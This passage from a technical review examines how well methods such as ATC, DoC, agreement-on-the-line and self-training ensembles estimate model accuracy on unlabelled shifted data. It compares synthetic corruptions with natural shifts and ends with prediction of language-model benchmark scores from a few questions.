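The other measures are also much harder to estimate than accuracy. Averaged over the three classification tasks, MOVAL's error was 3.1 points for accuracy, 8.1 for AUC (the chance that a random member of a class scores higher than a random non-member), 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision. All four errors are smaller than the best earlier method's, but a sensitivity estimate that is 16 points off doesn't help much in deciding whether a melanoma detector is safe. One likely reason for the larger error is that sensitivity depends on the probabilities of classes the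 model did not choose, and MOVAL usually divides the leftover probability equally among them. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise users who need a precision estimate to label a modest sample unless the class is reasonably common and its share is similar in the source and target data.

They also chose a different combination of estimators for each task and measure. If they based those choices on results from the target sets, new users should expect somewhat larger errors. Correcting the estimates for each class doesn't solve label shift. When the target set contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, these corrections reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7.

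### Fitting on one kind of shift and testing on another

The warning about testing only on edited images dates from 2021. Guillory and colleagues took 12 ImageNet models and fitted a line for each, relating a measure of shift to the drop in accuracy. They fitted the lines on 11 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, then tested them on eight other kinds, mostly blur, and on six natural sets. These were the three versions of ImageNet-V2, video frames, sketches and ImageNet-R. They also fitted lines on the natural sets and tested them on corruptions. These are the average errors in points:

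| Measure of shift | Corruptions → other corruptions | Corruptions → natural sets | Natural sets → the same other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 3.9 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| Difference in entropy | 4.5 | 7.5 | 18.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Rotation prediction | 9.3 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| Separability of source and target | 5.2 | 33.5 | 13.4 |

The last measure depends on how well a classifier can tell source images from target images. On other corruptions it was nearly as good as DoC. On natural sets it was off by 33.5 points, while assuming that accuracy had not changed was off by 23.

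Transfer from natural sets to corruptions was also poor, at least for the measures based on model outputs. On the same eight corruptions, DoC was off by 3.9 points when fitted on corruptions and 9.6 when fitted on natural sets. Fitting DoC to the wrong kind of shift could therefore be worse than using average confidence, which needs no fitting and was off by 7.6 points on those corruptions and 9.2 on the natural sets.

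Sketches and ImageNet-R were the hardest of the six natural sets to estimate accuracy on. Even DoC's error on them was larger than the error of plain average confidence on the other four. Errors were far larger on ImageNet-A, where average confidence was off by 47.6 points, and DoC was off by 38.9 after fitting on corruptions and by 29.3 after fitting on natural sets.

### ATC, dataset by dataset

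ATC needs no such fitting and has been more accurate on natural shifts. Garg and colleagues tested it with a DenseNet121 on images and DistilBERT, a small language model, on text. The table gives the average estimation errors in percentage points over four random seeds, after temperature scaling. "Disagreement" is the simple two-network version.

| Target data | Shift | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
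|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected | Natural | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Synthetic | 13.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural sets | Natural | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| FMoW (WILDS) | Natural | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| RxRx1 (WILDS) | Natural | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
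| Amazon reviews (WILDS) | Natural | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments (WILDS) | Natural | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |

The ATC column uses negative entropy for the image datasets. If ATC uses confidence instead, its estimation error falls from 4.9 points to 2.5 on ImageNet-C but rises from 0.8 to 2.2 on the natural ImageNet sets. A user without labels can't tell which score to choose.

The largest errors were on BREEDS. Depending on the dataset, ATC was off by 4.2 to 10.3 points on familiar subgroups and by 6.6 to 18.3 points on new ones. All the other methods did worse on the new subgroups, with errors above 20 points. New subgroups are common in practice, for example when a model that learned "dog" from some breeds is used on others.

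A method's error depends on the setup, as a comparison of these figures with those from the FRAP study shows. ATC's errors are similar in the two studies on FMoW (2.7 and 2.3 points) and on the natural ImageNet sets (0.8 and 1.5). On the re-collected CIFAR-10 images they are 2.9 and 12.7, which again suggests a problem with the CIFAR source data in the later study. For handwritten digits, both groups used the same three target collections but different small networks, and the ranking of ATC and average confidence reversed. Average confidence was off by 14.8 points and ATC by 3.5 in the tests by Garg and colleagues, compared with 2.0 and 13.8 in the FRAP study.

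### Ensembles that learn from their disagreements

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates accuracy by looking for individual mistakes. The method trains several networks, usually five, and counts the tested model's prediction on a target image as a mistake if it differs from their majority vote.

The first vote misses any mistake that most of the networks share. The method therefore gives the flagged images the majority's label, adds them to the training data with a small weight, retrains the networks and takes a new vote. It does this for five rounds. In a set of 1,000 images with 300 mistakes, the first vote might flag 200 and the last 290, so the estimated accuracy would fall from 80% to 71%, close to the true 70%. The method works only if the networks are right where the tested model is right,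 and either right or in disagreement with one another where it is wrong.

There are two versions. One trains the networks separately from random starting weights. The other trains one network to make source and target features look alike, and uses copies saved during training as the ensemble. These are the average errors in points for ordinary networks:

| Target data | Shift | Average confidence | Proxy risk | Random starts | Matched features |
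|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Natural | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Office-31 | Natural | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | Natural | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |

Proxy risk, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, trains a single network to disagree with the tested model as much as possible. The paper's claim to reduce error by "at least 70%" on iWildCam comes from the version with matched features, which reduces the error by 71%, from 11.9 points to 3.5. The version with random starts reduces it by 87%. The comparison omits DoC and ATC, and it uses ten pairs of source and target sets instead of the single WILDS split.

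The version with random starts is the best method on iWildCam but much worse than the other version on CIFAR-10-C. Chen, Liu and colleagues explain that matching features works badly when the mix of classes changes, as it does between camera traps. They acknowledge that users need some prior knowledge of their data to choose well between the two versions.

A method can also estimate accuracy to within 1.5 points while misidentifying which predictions are wrong. On iWildCam, the version with random starts had an F1 score of 0.79 for detecting errors. It flagged about as many photographs as the model got wrong, so roughly a fifth of the flagged predictions must have been correct, offset in the estimate by a similar number of mistakes that it missed.

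### Which way the estimates miss

Methods based on confidence tend to overstate performance. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues found that raw confidence did so consistently, on every measure they tested. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that average confidence tended to overstate accuracy, even when averaged over an ensemble. Better methods have the same tendency, but less strongly. ATC still overstated accuracy in 71% of cases in the tests of lower bounds described earlier.

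Proxy risk tends to understate accuracy, because its network learns to disagree even where the tested model is right.

### The error against the size of the fall

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the source data, and an estimate of its accuracy on the target set can be off by up to five percentage points. If true accuracy has fallen to 50%, the estimate will be between 45% and 55%, which is low enough to show that the model has failed. If true accuracy has fallen to 86%, the estimate will be between 81% and 91%, so it could indicate anything from a nine-point drop to a one-point gain.

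The natural baseline is therefore the error from assuming that nothing has changed, which is simply the fall itself. The main comparisons in the two 2026 studies and in those by Garg's and Chen's groups leave it out. Guillory and colleagues include it:

| Target data | Average fall in accuracy | DoC's error | Error as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight held-out corruptions | 33 | 3.9 | 12% |
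| Six natural sets | 23 | 5.0 | 22% |
| ImageNet-A | 87 | 38.9 | 45% |

DoC's errors on the corruptions and the natural sets differ by only about a percentage point, but as a fraction of the drop in accuracy, its error is nearly twice as large on the natural sets.

On milder natural shifts, even a small estimation error can be a large fraction of the drop in accuracy. The standard models that Koh's group tested on FMoW lost 6.7 points. If the networks in the later studies lost about as much, ATC's error of 2.7 points is about 40% of the drop, and COTT's error of 8.8 points is larger than the drop. On the re-collected CIFAR-10 images, the models in the original study lost between 3 and 15 points. ATC's average error on those images is 2.9 points, which is small enough to detect the largest of those drops but about as large as the smallest.

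## Are natural shifts a harder test than synthetic corruptions, and why?

Most label-free methods do worse on natural shifts than on synthetic corruptions, but naturalness explains little of this gap, because some unedited test sets are easy and some edited ones are among the hardest. Explaining the gap requires identifying the property of the data that makes the methods do worse and showing that corruptions usually lack it.

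Natural shifts mainly cause trouble for methods that rely on something learned from the source data. An accuracy estimate from a random labelled sample of the target data is correct on average under any shift. Zhang and colleagues also found that their ranking of test selection methods barely changed between types of shift.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

Adding synthetic fog to a photograph of a frog doesn't change the image's label or how annotators use the word "frog", so such corruptions nearly rule out concept shift. They also rule out label shift, because researchers corrupt every image in the test set and each class keeps its share. CIFAR-10-C therefore satisfies the main assumption behind COT and COTT, which rank models on it with correlations of 0.980 and 0.990. On TerraInc, where the mix of animals differs between camera locations, their correlations are −0.122 and −0.062.

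Natural sets differ in how much concept shift they contain. Nearly every method works on NICO++, a collection of objects against different backgrounds, and Yu and colleagues suggest this is because its concept shift is small. *NICO++* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports significantly less concept shift than in similar collections, and about as much covariate shift as in PACS and DomainNet. It estimates concept shift using a model trained on the source data and another trained on the target data as stand-ins for the two labelling rules. But a source model can misclassify unfamiliar images even when the labelling rule is the same, so the estimate may count some covariate shift as concept shift.

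Concept shift probably matters more for tabular data than for photographs. People label pictures fairly consistently, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), whereas tables often lack variables that affect the outcome. Two workers of the same age, education and occupation may earn different amounts in different states, and if the table omits local wages, the model receives identical inputs with different correct answers.

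There is little direct evidence of concept shift in the image datasets on which label-free methods fail. Ecologists label camera-trap bursts in two ways, but each is about as common in iWildCam's source data as in its target data. In Camelyon17, the stain changes while the diagnosis and the class shares stay the same, yet only two of the ten methods in ODP-Bench rank models well on it.

A synthetic corruption can also make the labelled object unrecognisable. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used the middle of the five severity levels in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. At the highest level, an image may still be labelled "frog" even though nobody could recognise the frog. This may be one reason why TinyImageNet-C is the hardest synthetic set in ODP-Bench, which uses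 it only at the highest severity.

### When an edit changes what the data mean

Concept shift can occur even when the labels are unchanged. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because users listen less, or because a failed join between two database tables fills in zeros for users who are still active.

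Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are inactive and 60 of them cancel, while 90 of the 900 active users do. The model predicts that every inactive user will cancel and every active user will stay, so it is right about 60 + 810 = 870 users, or 87%. The next month, 550 of 1,000 users have zero recorded activity:

| Cause of the extra zeros | Importance weighting's estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Users became less active, and 60% of inactive users still cancel | 73.5% | 73.5% |
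| A failed join wrote zeros for 450 active users | 73.5% | 51% |

Importance weighting, the reweighting method for covariate shift, assumes that a recorded zero means the same thing as it did before the shift. Its accuracy estimate is exactly right in the first case and 22.5 points too high in the second. The recorded activity is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only these records can tell them apart.

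Leest and colleagues ran this comparison on real subscription data with simulated changes. They also tested a form of optimal transport that makes the opposite assumption. It pairs each new record with a labelled source record, on the premise that the recorded values have changed and the outcomes have not. (COT, which matches class shares, is a different method.) These are the average errors in estimating the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, multiplied by 100:

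| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| A join failed | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works for the change it assumes but fails when both changes occur together. In that case, assuming no change works best, probably because one change raised the F1 score and the other lowered it.

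Importance weighting handles the change in people's behaviour almost perfectly but does not work on the failed join. Like an image corruption, the failed join alters the inputs and keeps the labels. It is harder than an image corruption because its filled-in zeros look exactly like real ones. Image corruptions seldom turn one valid input into another in this way. For example, a blurred frog rarely looks like a sharp deer.

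Leest and colleagues' method reproduces each known fault on labelled source data, using records such as a log of failed joins. It then reweights the result to match the new population, using only features that the fault didn't affect. When values were missing and the population had also changed, its average error in estimating accuracy was 1.7 points on 12 public datasets, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting. On the subscription data, the errors were 3.0 and 4.9 points. The researchers gave the method a full description of each fault in these tests, which might not be available in a real incident. In a 12-week illustration, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled. That fall was in the data before the researchers added any faults.

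### How a wide range of accuracies inflates correlations

A score can be equally accurate on two collections of results and still have very different correlations. Suppose a score equals true accuracy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of *s* points, the correlation between score and accuracy is

s / √(s² + 3²).

| Spread of true accuracies (standard deviation) | Correlation |
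|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.98 |
| 7 points | 0.92 |
| 3 points | 0.71 |
| 1 point | 0.32 |

The score misses by 2.4 points on average in every row. For bell-shaped data, the rank correlations are within 0.02 of these values.

Synthetic corruptions come in severity levels, which spread accuracies over a wide, orderly range and make even average confidence look like a nearly perfect predictor of accuracy. A re-collected test set such as CIFAR-10.1 has no such levels. Networks whose accuracies are within a few points of each other on CIFAR-10 may be about as close on CIFAR-10.1, whereas heavy noise could make their accuracies differ widely.

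For the 57 CIFAR-10 models in ODP-Bench, the average correlation falls from 0.92 on corrupted images to 0.62 on CIFAR-10.1. By the formula, narrowing alone could explain this drop if the noise stayed the same and the models' accuracies were about a third as spread out on CIFAR-10.1 as on the corrupted images. That is plausible for models of similar quality, and anyone with the accuracies could check it.

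Averaging results over severity levels can also hide changes in how models rank. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compared models at seven levels of contrast, one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, and found that their ranking can change from level to level.

A narrow range can only pull a correlation towards zero, so it can't explain why some scores rank models backwards. Excluding MDE and DoC, whose correlations in ODP-Bench are hard to interpret, the four synthetic sets have no negative correlations, while the 22 natural sets have eight below −0.3 and the three subpopulation sets have nine. The eight on natural sets all come from WILDS datasets: three from CivilComments, two each from Camelyon17 and RxRx1, and one from FMoW. The three on CivilComments belong to COT, the nuclear norm and the dispersion score. COT and the nuclear norm both depend on the mix of classes.

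The range of accuracies on Camelyon17 isn't narrow. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs of the same network. If the accuracies of the ODP-Bench models vary at least that much, ATC's correlation of 0.296 would require noise of about 20 points, so the low correlation on this dataset must come from the score itself.

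### Do results on corruptions carry over?

Many methods use settings or regression lines fitted on corrupted images. In Guillory and colleagues' tests, such lines often gave poor estimates on natural sets, but lines fitted on natural sets could also do badly on corruptions. Much of the problem therefore comes from fitting on one kind of shift and testing on another.

Ranking models needs no fitted line, so fitting can't explain the gap in rankings, but the way methods were selected might. Yu and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, where many methods do well, are the datasets that earlier papers used most. Researchers would probably have revised or dropped a new score that failed on these datasets, so the published methods may suit corruptions partly because of this selection. The size of this effect is unknown.

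None of this would matter much if a model's behaviour on corruptions predicted its behaviour on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. More accurate models usually do better on every test set, so they first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. Their measure, *effective robustness*, is

accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy expected from the ordinary test set,

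where the expected value comes from a line fitted to standard models. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should score 64.2%. If it scores 66%, its effective robustness is 1.8 points.

Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Taori and colleagues found that some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others, but none consistently predicted every natural shift. Training on brightness changes or blur didn't make models substantially more robust to newly collected datasets.

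The 0.24 is partly due to the narrow range on ImageNet-V2. Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy there almost perfectly, and the highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues list among the more accurate models is 2.1 points, which leaves little for any measure to predict. On ImageNet-R, where models differ more, a network trained on heavily edited images scored 11.2 points above expectation, and one trained against adversarial attacks scored 22.7 points above. Robustness to edits can therefore extend to some natural shifts, which seem to include art and cartoons. *CNS-Bench* adds that ImageNet-R also contains large changes in shape and perspective, so style may not be the whole reason.

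Better-chosen corruptions might better predict robustness to natural shifts. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much training a network on one of 40 corruptions helped it with another. They used the results to sort the corruptions into six groups, such as blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting. Then they built thousands of test sets from random selections of corruptions and correlated the accuracy losses of 21 models on each set with their losses on five natural test sets.

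Correlations were higher when the corruptions came from more groups. The average was 0.668 with six corruptions from two groups and 0.716 with one from each of the six groups. Using three from each group gave 0.748, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for two existing sets, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Selecting corruptions unevenly across groups lowered the average from 0.740 to as little as 0.680. For ImageNet-V2, however, the existing sets had higher correlations (0.86 to 0.92) than the new ones (0.785).

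This doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues, because Laugros and colleagues measured the raw loss of accuracy. Their models range from a small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt trained on extra data, and strong models tend to lose less on both corrupted and natural images. Differences in ordinary accuracy could therefore produce much of the correlation. The improvement over ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P is also uncertain. With 21 models, a correlation near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, although the difference is somewhat more reliable because the same models are compared on both sets.

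More recent evidence comes from driving scenes. Agnihotri and colleagues tested networks that label every pixel of a street photograph, and compared their performance on edited images with their performance in real bad weather. Across models, the average over 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on the real photographs. Individual corruptions varied widely:

| Edited images | Real photographs | Correlation |
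|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's resemblance to the real condition doesn't reliably indicate how useful it will be. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong correlation, but it uses images from the same two sources, so it adds little independent support.

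Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. Their figures don't control for performance in clear weather, so the 0.759 may partly reflect that models that do well in clear weather also do well in other conditions. The real photographs also show streets similar to those in the training data, with the same classes but different weather, so this natural shift is already close to a synthetic corruption. The result provides little evidence about shifts such as a new species at a camera trap, or about how close an accuracy estimate would be to the true accuracy.

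### Misleading cues and confident mistakes

Blur and noise mostly weaken the evidence in an image, and a model's confidence tends to fall with its accuracy. A misleading cue adds evidence for the wrong class. Suppose a model decides whether a person is blond by adding up a score, and converts the total *d* into a probability of "blond" with 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Blond hair adds 1, a woman's face adds 3, and a man's face subtracts 3, because most blond people in the training data were women. If blur halves every contribution, the model's predictions are:

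| Image | Total | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman, sharp | 4 | Blond (right) | 98% |
| Blond woman, blurred | 2 | Blond (right) | 88% |
| Blond man, sharp | −2 | Not blond (wrong) | 88% |

A method that uses only confidence treats the last two images identically. It can estimate accuracy well on blurred photographs and fail on photographs of blond men, even if the average confidence is the same on both sets.

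Yu and colleagues' test on single categories of PACS fits this account, since methods that fail on the subpopulation sets did much better there. The misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds were added by editing, yet the average correlation on it, excluding MDE, is only 0.06. Synthetic changes can therefore create misleading cues too, but the standard corruptions don't, because they apply the same noise or fog to every class.

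### How researchers collected the images

Some of the difficulty comes from small test sets, which make measured accuracy noisy. On 2,000 images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.67 points. If the models' underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of only 1 point, even a score that matched them perfectly would correlate with the measured accuracies at about 0.83. CelebA's target set has just 180 images, so the standard error at 50% accuracy is 3.7 points.

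Size can't explain the failures on the larger sets. iWildCam and Camelyon17 have tens of thousands of target images each, which would put the standard error below a quarter of a point if the images were independent. (Photographs from the same burst are not, so the real figure for iWildCam is higher.)

Selection effects are harder to spot. ImageNet-V2 was meant to match ImageNet in *selection frequency*, the share of annotators who agree that an image fits its label. Recht and colleagues asked about ten annotators per image and chose new photographs whose measured frequencies matched the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a bias in this step. The new photographs came from a pool with many doubtful images, while ImageNet's creators had already removed most of theirs. So if eight of ten annotators approve a new image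 and eight of ten approve an old one, the new image is more likely to be a doubtful one approved by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model to estimate the size of the effect. They assume that selection frequencies in the unfiltered pool follow a bell-like curve centred on 50%, and that those in ImageNet follow a similar curve shifted towards higher frequencies. With *n* annotators per image, the new dataset is then a mixture in which a share n/(n + 4) matches ImageNet and the rest matches the unfiltered pool. With ten annotators, 71% matches ImageNet and 29% matches the pool.

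To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas the original measurements were 71% and 73%. The researchers then reweighted the ImageNet-V2 images to match ImageNet's selection frequencies and corrected for the remaining noise. This reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this estimate, image selection accounts for about 8.1 points of the drop.

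Another possible cause is that many photographs show more than one object. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models using new annotations that list every valid label. About 48% of ImageNet-V2 images had several valid labels, compared with 16% of ImageNet images. When a prediction counted as right if it matched any valid label, the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and for 78 models it was under one point.

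But different teams annotated the two datasets. An earlier study cited by Anzaku and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each and found several valid labels on 30.0% of ImageNet images and 34.4% of ImageNet-V2 images. More generous labelling of the new dataset could therefore account for part of the smaller fall. This explanation also cannot be added to Engstrom and colleagues' 8.1 points, because annotators may approve a label less often when the photograph contains several objects.

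ImageNet-V2 is still a reasonable test of accuracy estimation despite both findings, because the models did match the official labels less often and a method should report that. But the findings change what the test means, since much of this "natural" shift seems to be an increase in doubtful or crowded photographs. Methods that use source accuracy still rank models on it almost perfectly, and the selection bias explains why accuracy could fall without disturbing the ranking.

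### Is "natural" the property that matters?

The evidence suggests that whether a shift is natural matters mostly because natural shifts tend to have other properties that make them hard. A shift is hard for a label-free method if it breaks the link between the method's score and accuracy, and natural shifts can do this in more ways. They can change the class proportions, alter the relation between inputs and labels, or expose a misleading cue. Standard corruptions do almost none of these things. Synthetic edits that do, such as Waterbirds and the failed join, are also hard, while most methods work reasonably well on natural shifts that mainly change the background, as in NICO++.

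Of these explanations, misleading cues have the best evidence on the image datasets, though it comes from only three small target sets. The effect of a narrow range follows from arithmetic, but no one has measured how much of the gap between corrupted and natural sets it explains. Concept shift has the strongest theoretical support, because no label-free method can detect a change that leaves the inputs unaltered, but there is little proof that it caused the failures on photographs.

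None of these explanations fits Camelyon17 well. Its class shares are fixed, the diagnosis doesn't depend on the stain, the accuracies vary widely and the target set is large. Networks may respond to an unfamiliar stain with confident but erratic predictions, which would also explain why training runs that differ only in their random seed produce such different results. If so, these methods can fail under covariate shift alone when the new inputs are far enough from the source data, and a developer couldn't trust an estimate just because the labelling rule had stayed the same.

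Researchers could test the range explanation directly with ODP-Bench's public models by choosing groups of CIFAR-10 models whose accuracies are equally spread out on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10.1, then comparing the rank correlations again. If the gap disappeared, range would explain it. If it remained, they could resample the classes or add a misleading cue to the corrupted images, one change at a time, and see which lowers the correlations to the level seen on CIFAR-10.1.

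## Do the findings hold for large pretrained models and language models?

Most of the findings hold where researchers have checked them, but researchers have mainly checked small models and have rarely tested language models on naturally shifted data. Much of the work on language models is also about a different problem, predicting how well a new model will do on an old test.

### Starting weights and architecture

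A pretrained model first learns from a large, general dataset. A developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a specific task. Yu and colleagues used PACS, an image dataset with four visual styles, to compare three kinds of pretraining. Supervised pretraining teaches a network to predict class labels, MoCo teaches it to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair, and CLIP teaches it to match images with text.

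ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT all ranked models better after MoCo than after supervised pretraining, and best after CLIP. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks pretrained without class labels are less overconfident. Agreement-on-the-line, however, did best with supervised pretraining. When they compared architectures, they found that most methods, with the exception of ATC, ranked models less well for ViT-B/16, a transformer, than for the smaller ResNet-50.

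This test is small, with only 30 models for each held-out style. They cover five random seeds for each combination of three kinds of pretraining and two architectures, so each pretraining result uses 10 models per style and each architecture result uses 15. Models that differ only in their seed probably have similar accuracies, so a score's rank correlation depends mostly on whether it orders the groups correctly. If one architecture is always more accurate than the other, a score that ranks the two architectures correctly but orders the models within each at random has an average rank correlation of 0.76 over the 10 models. With 15 models in three groups, the same kind of score averages 0.89. One misplaced group could therefore explain a large drop. ViT-B/16 is also small by current standards, with about 86 million parameters, so the result is weak support for Yu and colleagues' conclusion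 that larger models are generally harder to predict.

The benchmark has only two text datasets, Amazon reviews and CivilComments. On Amazon reviews, the rank correlation was 0.81 for agreement, 0.75 for ATC and 0.64 for COTT, while no other method exceeded 0.13. The same three methods, which all use source accuracy, also performed best on CivilComments.

### Agreement among fine-tuned models

Yu and colleagues argue that agreement works better with supervised pretraining because agreement rates then match accuracy more closely. But that match depends on calibration, and their appendix shows that agreement ranked models very well on RxRx1, where calibration was poor. Another possible explanation is that models with the same starting weights share too many mistakes.

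Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied that problem in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*. Agreement-on-the-line works only if agreement between models falls in step with their accuracy from the source data to the target set. Light fine-tuning barely changes the pretrained weights, so the models may give the same wrong answers. Their agreement then hardly falls, and the estimated accuracies are too high.

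The researchers fine-tuned many copies of one model, varying one thing at a time: the random starting values of the head (the last layer, which turns features into an answer), the order of the training examples, or which 10% of the training data each copy received. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a model that is 50% accurate is a 10% error.

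| Target data | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, images | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

The image models are linear probes on CLIP, so only the head was trained. The text models are small versions of GPT-2 and OPT with every layer fine-tuned.

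Random heads were the only reliable source of diversity, but their advantage varied. When training changed all of CLIP's layers, the estimation error on CIFAR-10-C was 29% with random heads and 34% with data subsets. For linear probes on GPT-2, the error on SNLI was slightly lower with data subsets (5.3%) than with random heads (5.9%). When GPT-2 generated its answers instead of selecting a passage from the text, all three sources of diversity worked, with average errors between 1.3 and 3.5 points of F1.

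Percentage errors of this kind can also be misleading. On one part of OfficeHome, data subsets gave an average error of 3,078%. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, at least one model's true accuracy must have been below about 3%. The researchers stopped training at different points to get a wide range of accuracies, and barely trained models can dominate such an average.

Saxena and colleagues then compared agreement with methods based on confidence. For text, they mixed fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, with up to 7 billion parameters. These models all lay on nearly the same accuracy line, although they had learned from different collections of text. Image models with different pretraining can lie on different lines, so the image tests used only CLIP. These are again errors as a percentage of the true score:

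| Target data | Agreement (ALine-S) | ATC | DoC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| FMoW | 7.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| OfficeHome, mean of four styles | 11.9 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 29.9 |
| Question answering, mean of four new text sources | 4.2 | 13.2 | 6.7 | 29.4 |
| SNLI | 2.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| iWildCam | 25.3 | 37.3 | 69.6 | 57.3 |
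| Camelyon17 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Ten kinds of noise and blur | 49.5 | 23.4 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The main comparison leaves out the last three rows because the agreement rates there did not lie close enough to a line (an R-squared of 0.95 or less). Excluding them is fair to the method because a user can run the same check without labels. But ten of the 12 excluded shifts are synthetic corruptions, which produced some of the worst failures for these CLIP classifiers. On those ten, agreement's error was twice ATC's.

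The method has a serious limit for language models, because many users prompt them without fine-tuning. Saxena and colleagues tested versions of one model, OLMo 7B, saved at different points in its pretraining, without fine-tuning them. Source and target scores were only weakly related, so there was no useful line to fit.

### Predicting a benchmark score from a few questions

Running a large language model on a benchmark with tens of thousands of questions is expensive, even if every question already has an answer key. Benchmark prediction estimates the full score from a small number of questions, using earlier models' results. Suppose nearly every earlier model got question 17 and 40 similar questions either all right or all wrong. A tester can then ask a new model only question 17 of these and count the result 41 times.

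In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) chose 100 of the 14,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and used them to estimate models' accuracy on the whole test. Their estimates were off by less than two percentage points on average. With a random sample of 100 questions, the average error would be nearly four points for a model that is 65% accurate.

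The saving depends on the new model behaving like the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one test they picked the new models at random. In the other, the weaker half of the models served as the earlier ones and the best 30% as the new ones. These are average errors in percentage points for five of the methods:

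| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Better models, 50 questions | Better models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random choice with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Weighted clusters of questions | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| GP-IRT (from *tinyBenchmarks*) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The second method picks questions at random and fits a regression from earlier models' answers on those questions to their full scores. It beat most of the methods that choose questions carefully when the new models were similar to the earlier ones. But when the new models were better, its error was almost three times that of random sampling without the regression, and asking four times as many questions barely helped.

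A simplified example shows why. Suppose earlier models average 50%, and the regression moves each new model's sample score two-fifths of the way towards that average. If a new model similar to the earlier ones gets 60% on the sample, part of that is probably luck, so the regression's estimate of 56% is sensible. If a much better model has a true score of 85%, its estimate will be about 71%, which is 14 points too low. GP-IRT, which models the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model, did not fail this badly, but it lost its advantage over random choice.

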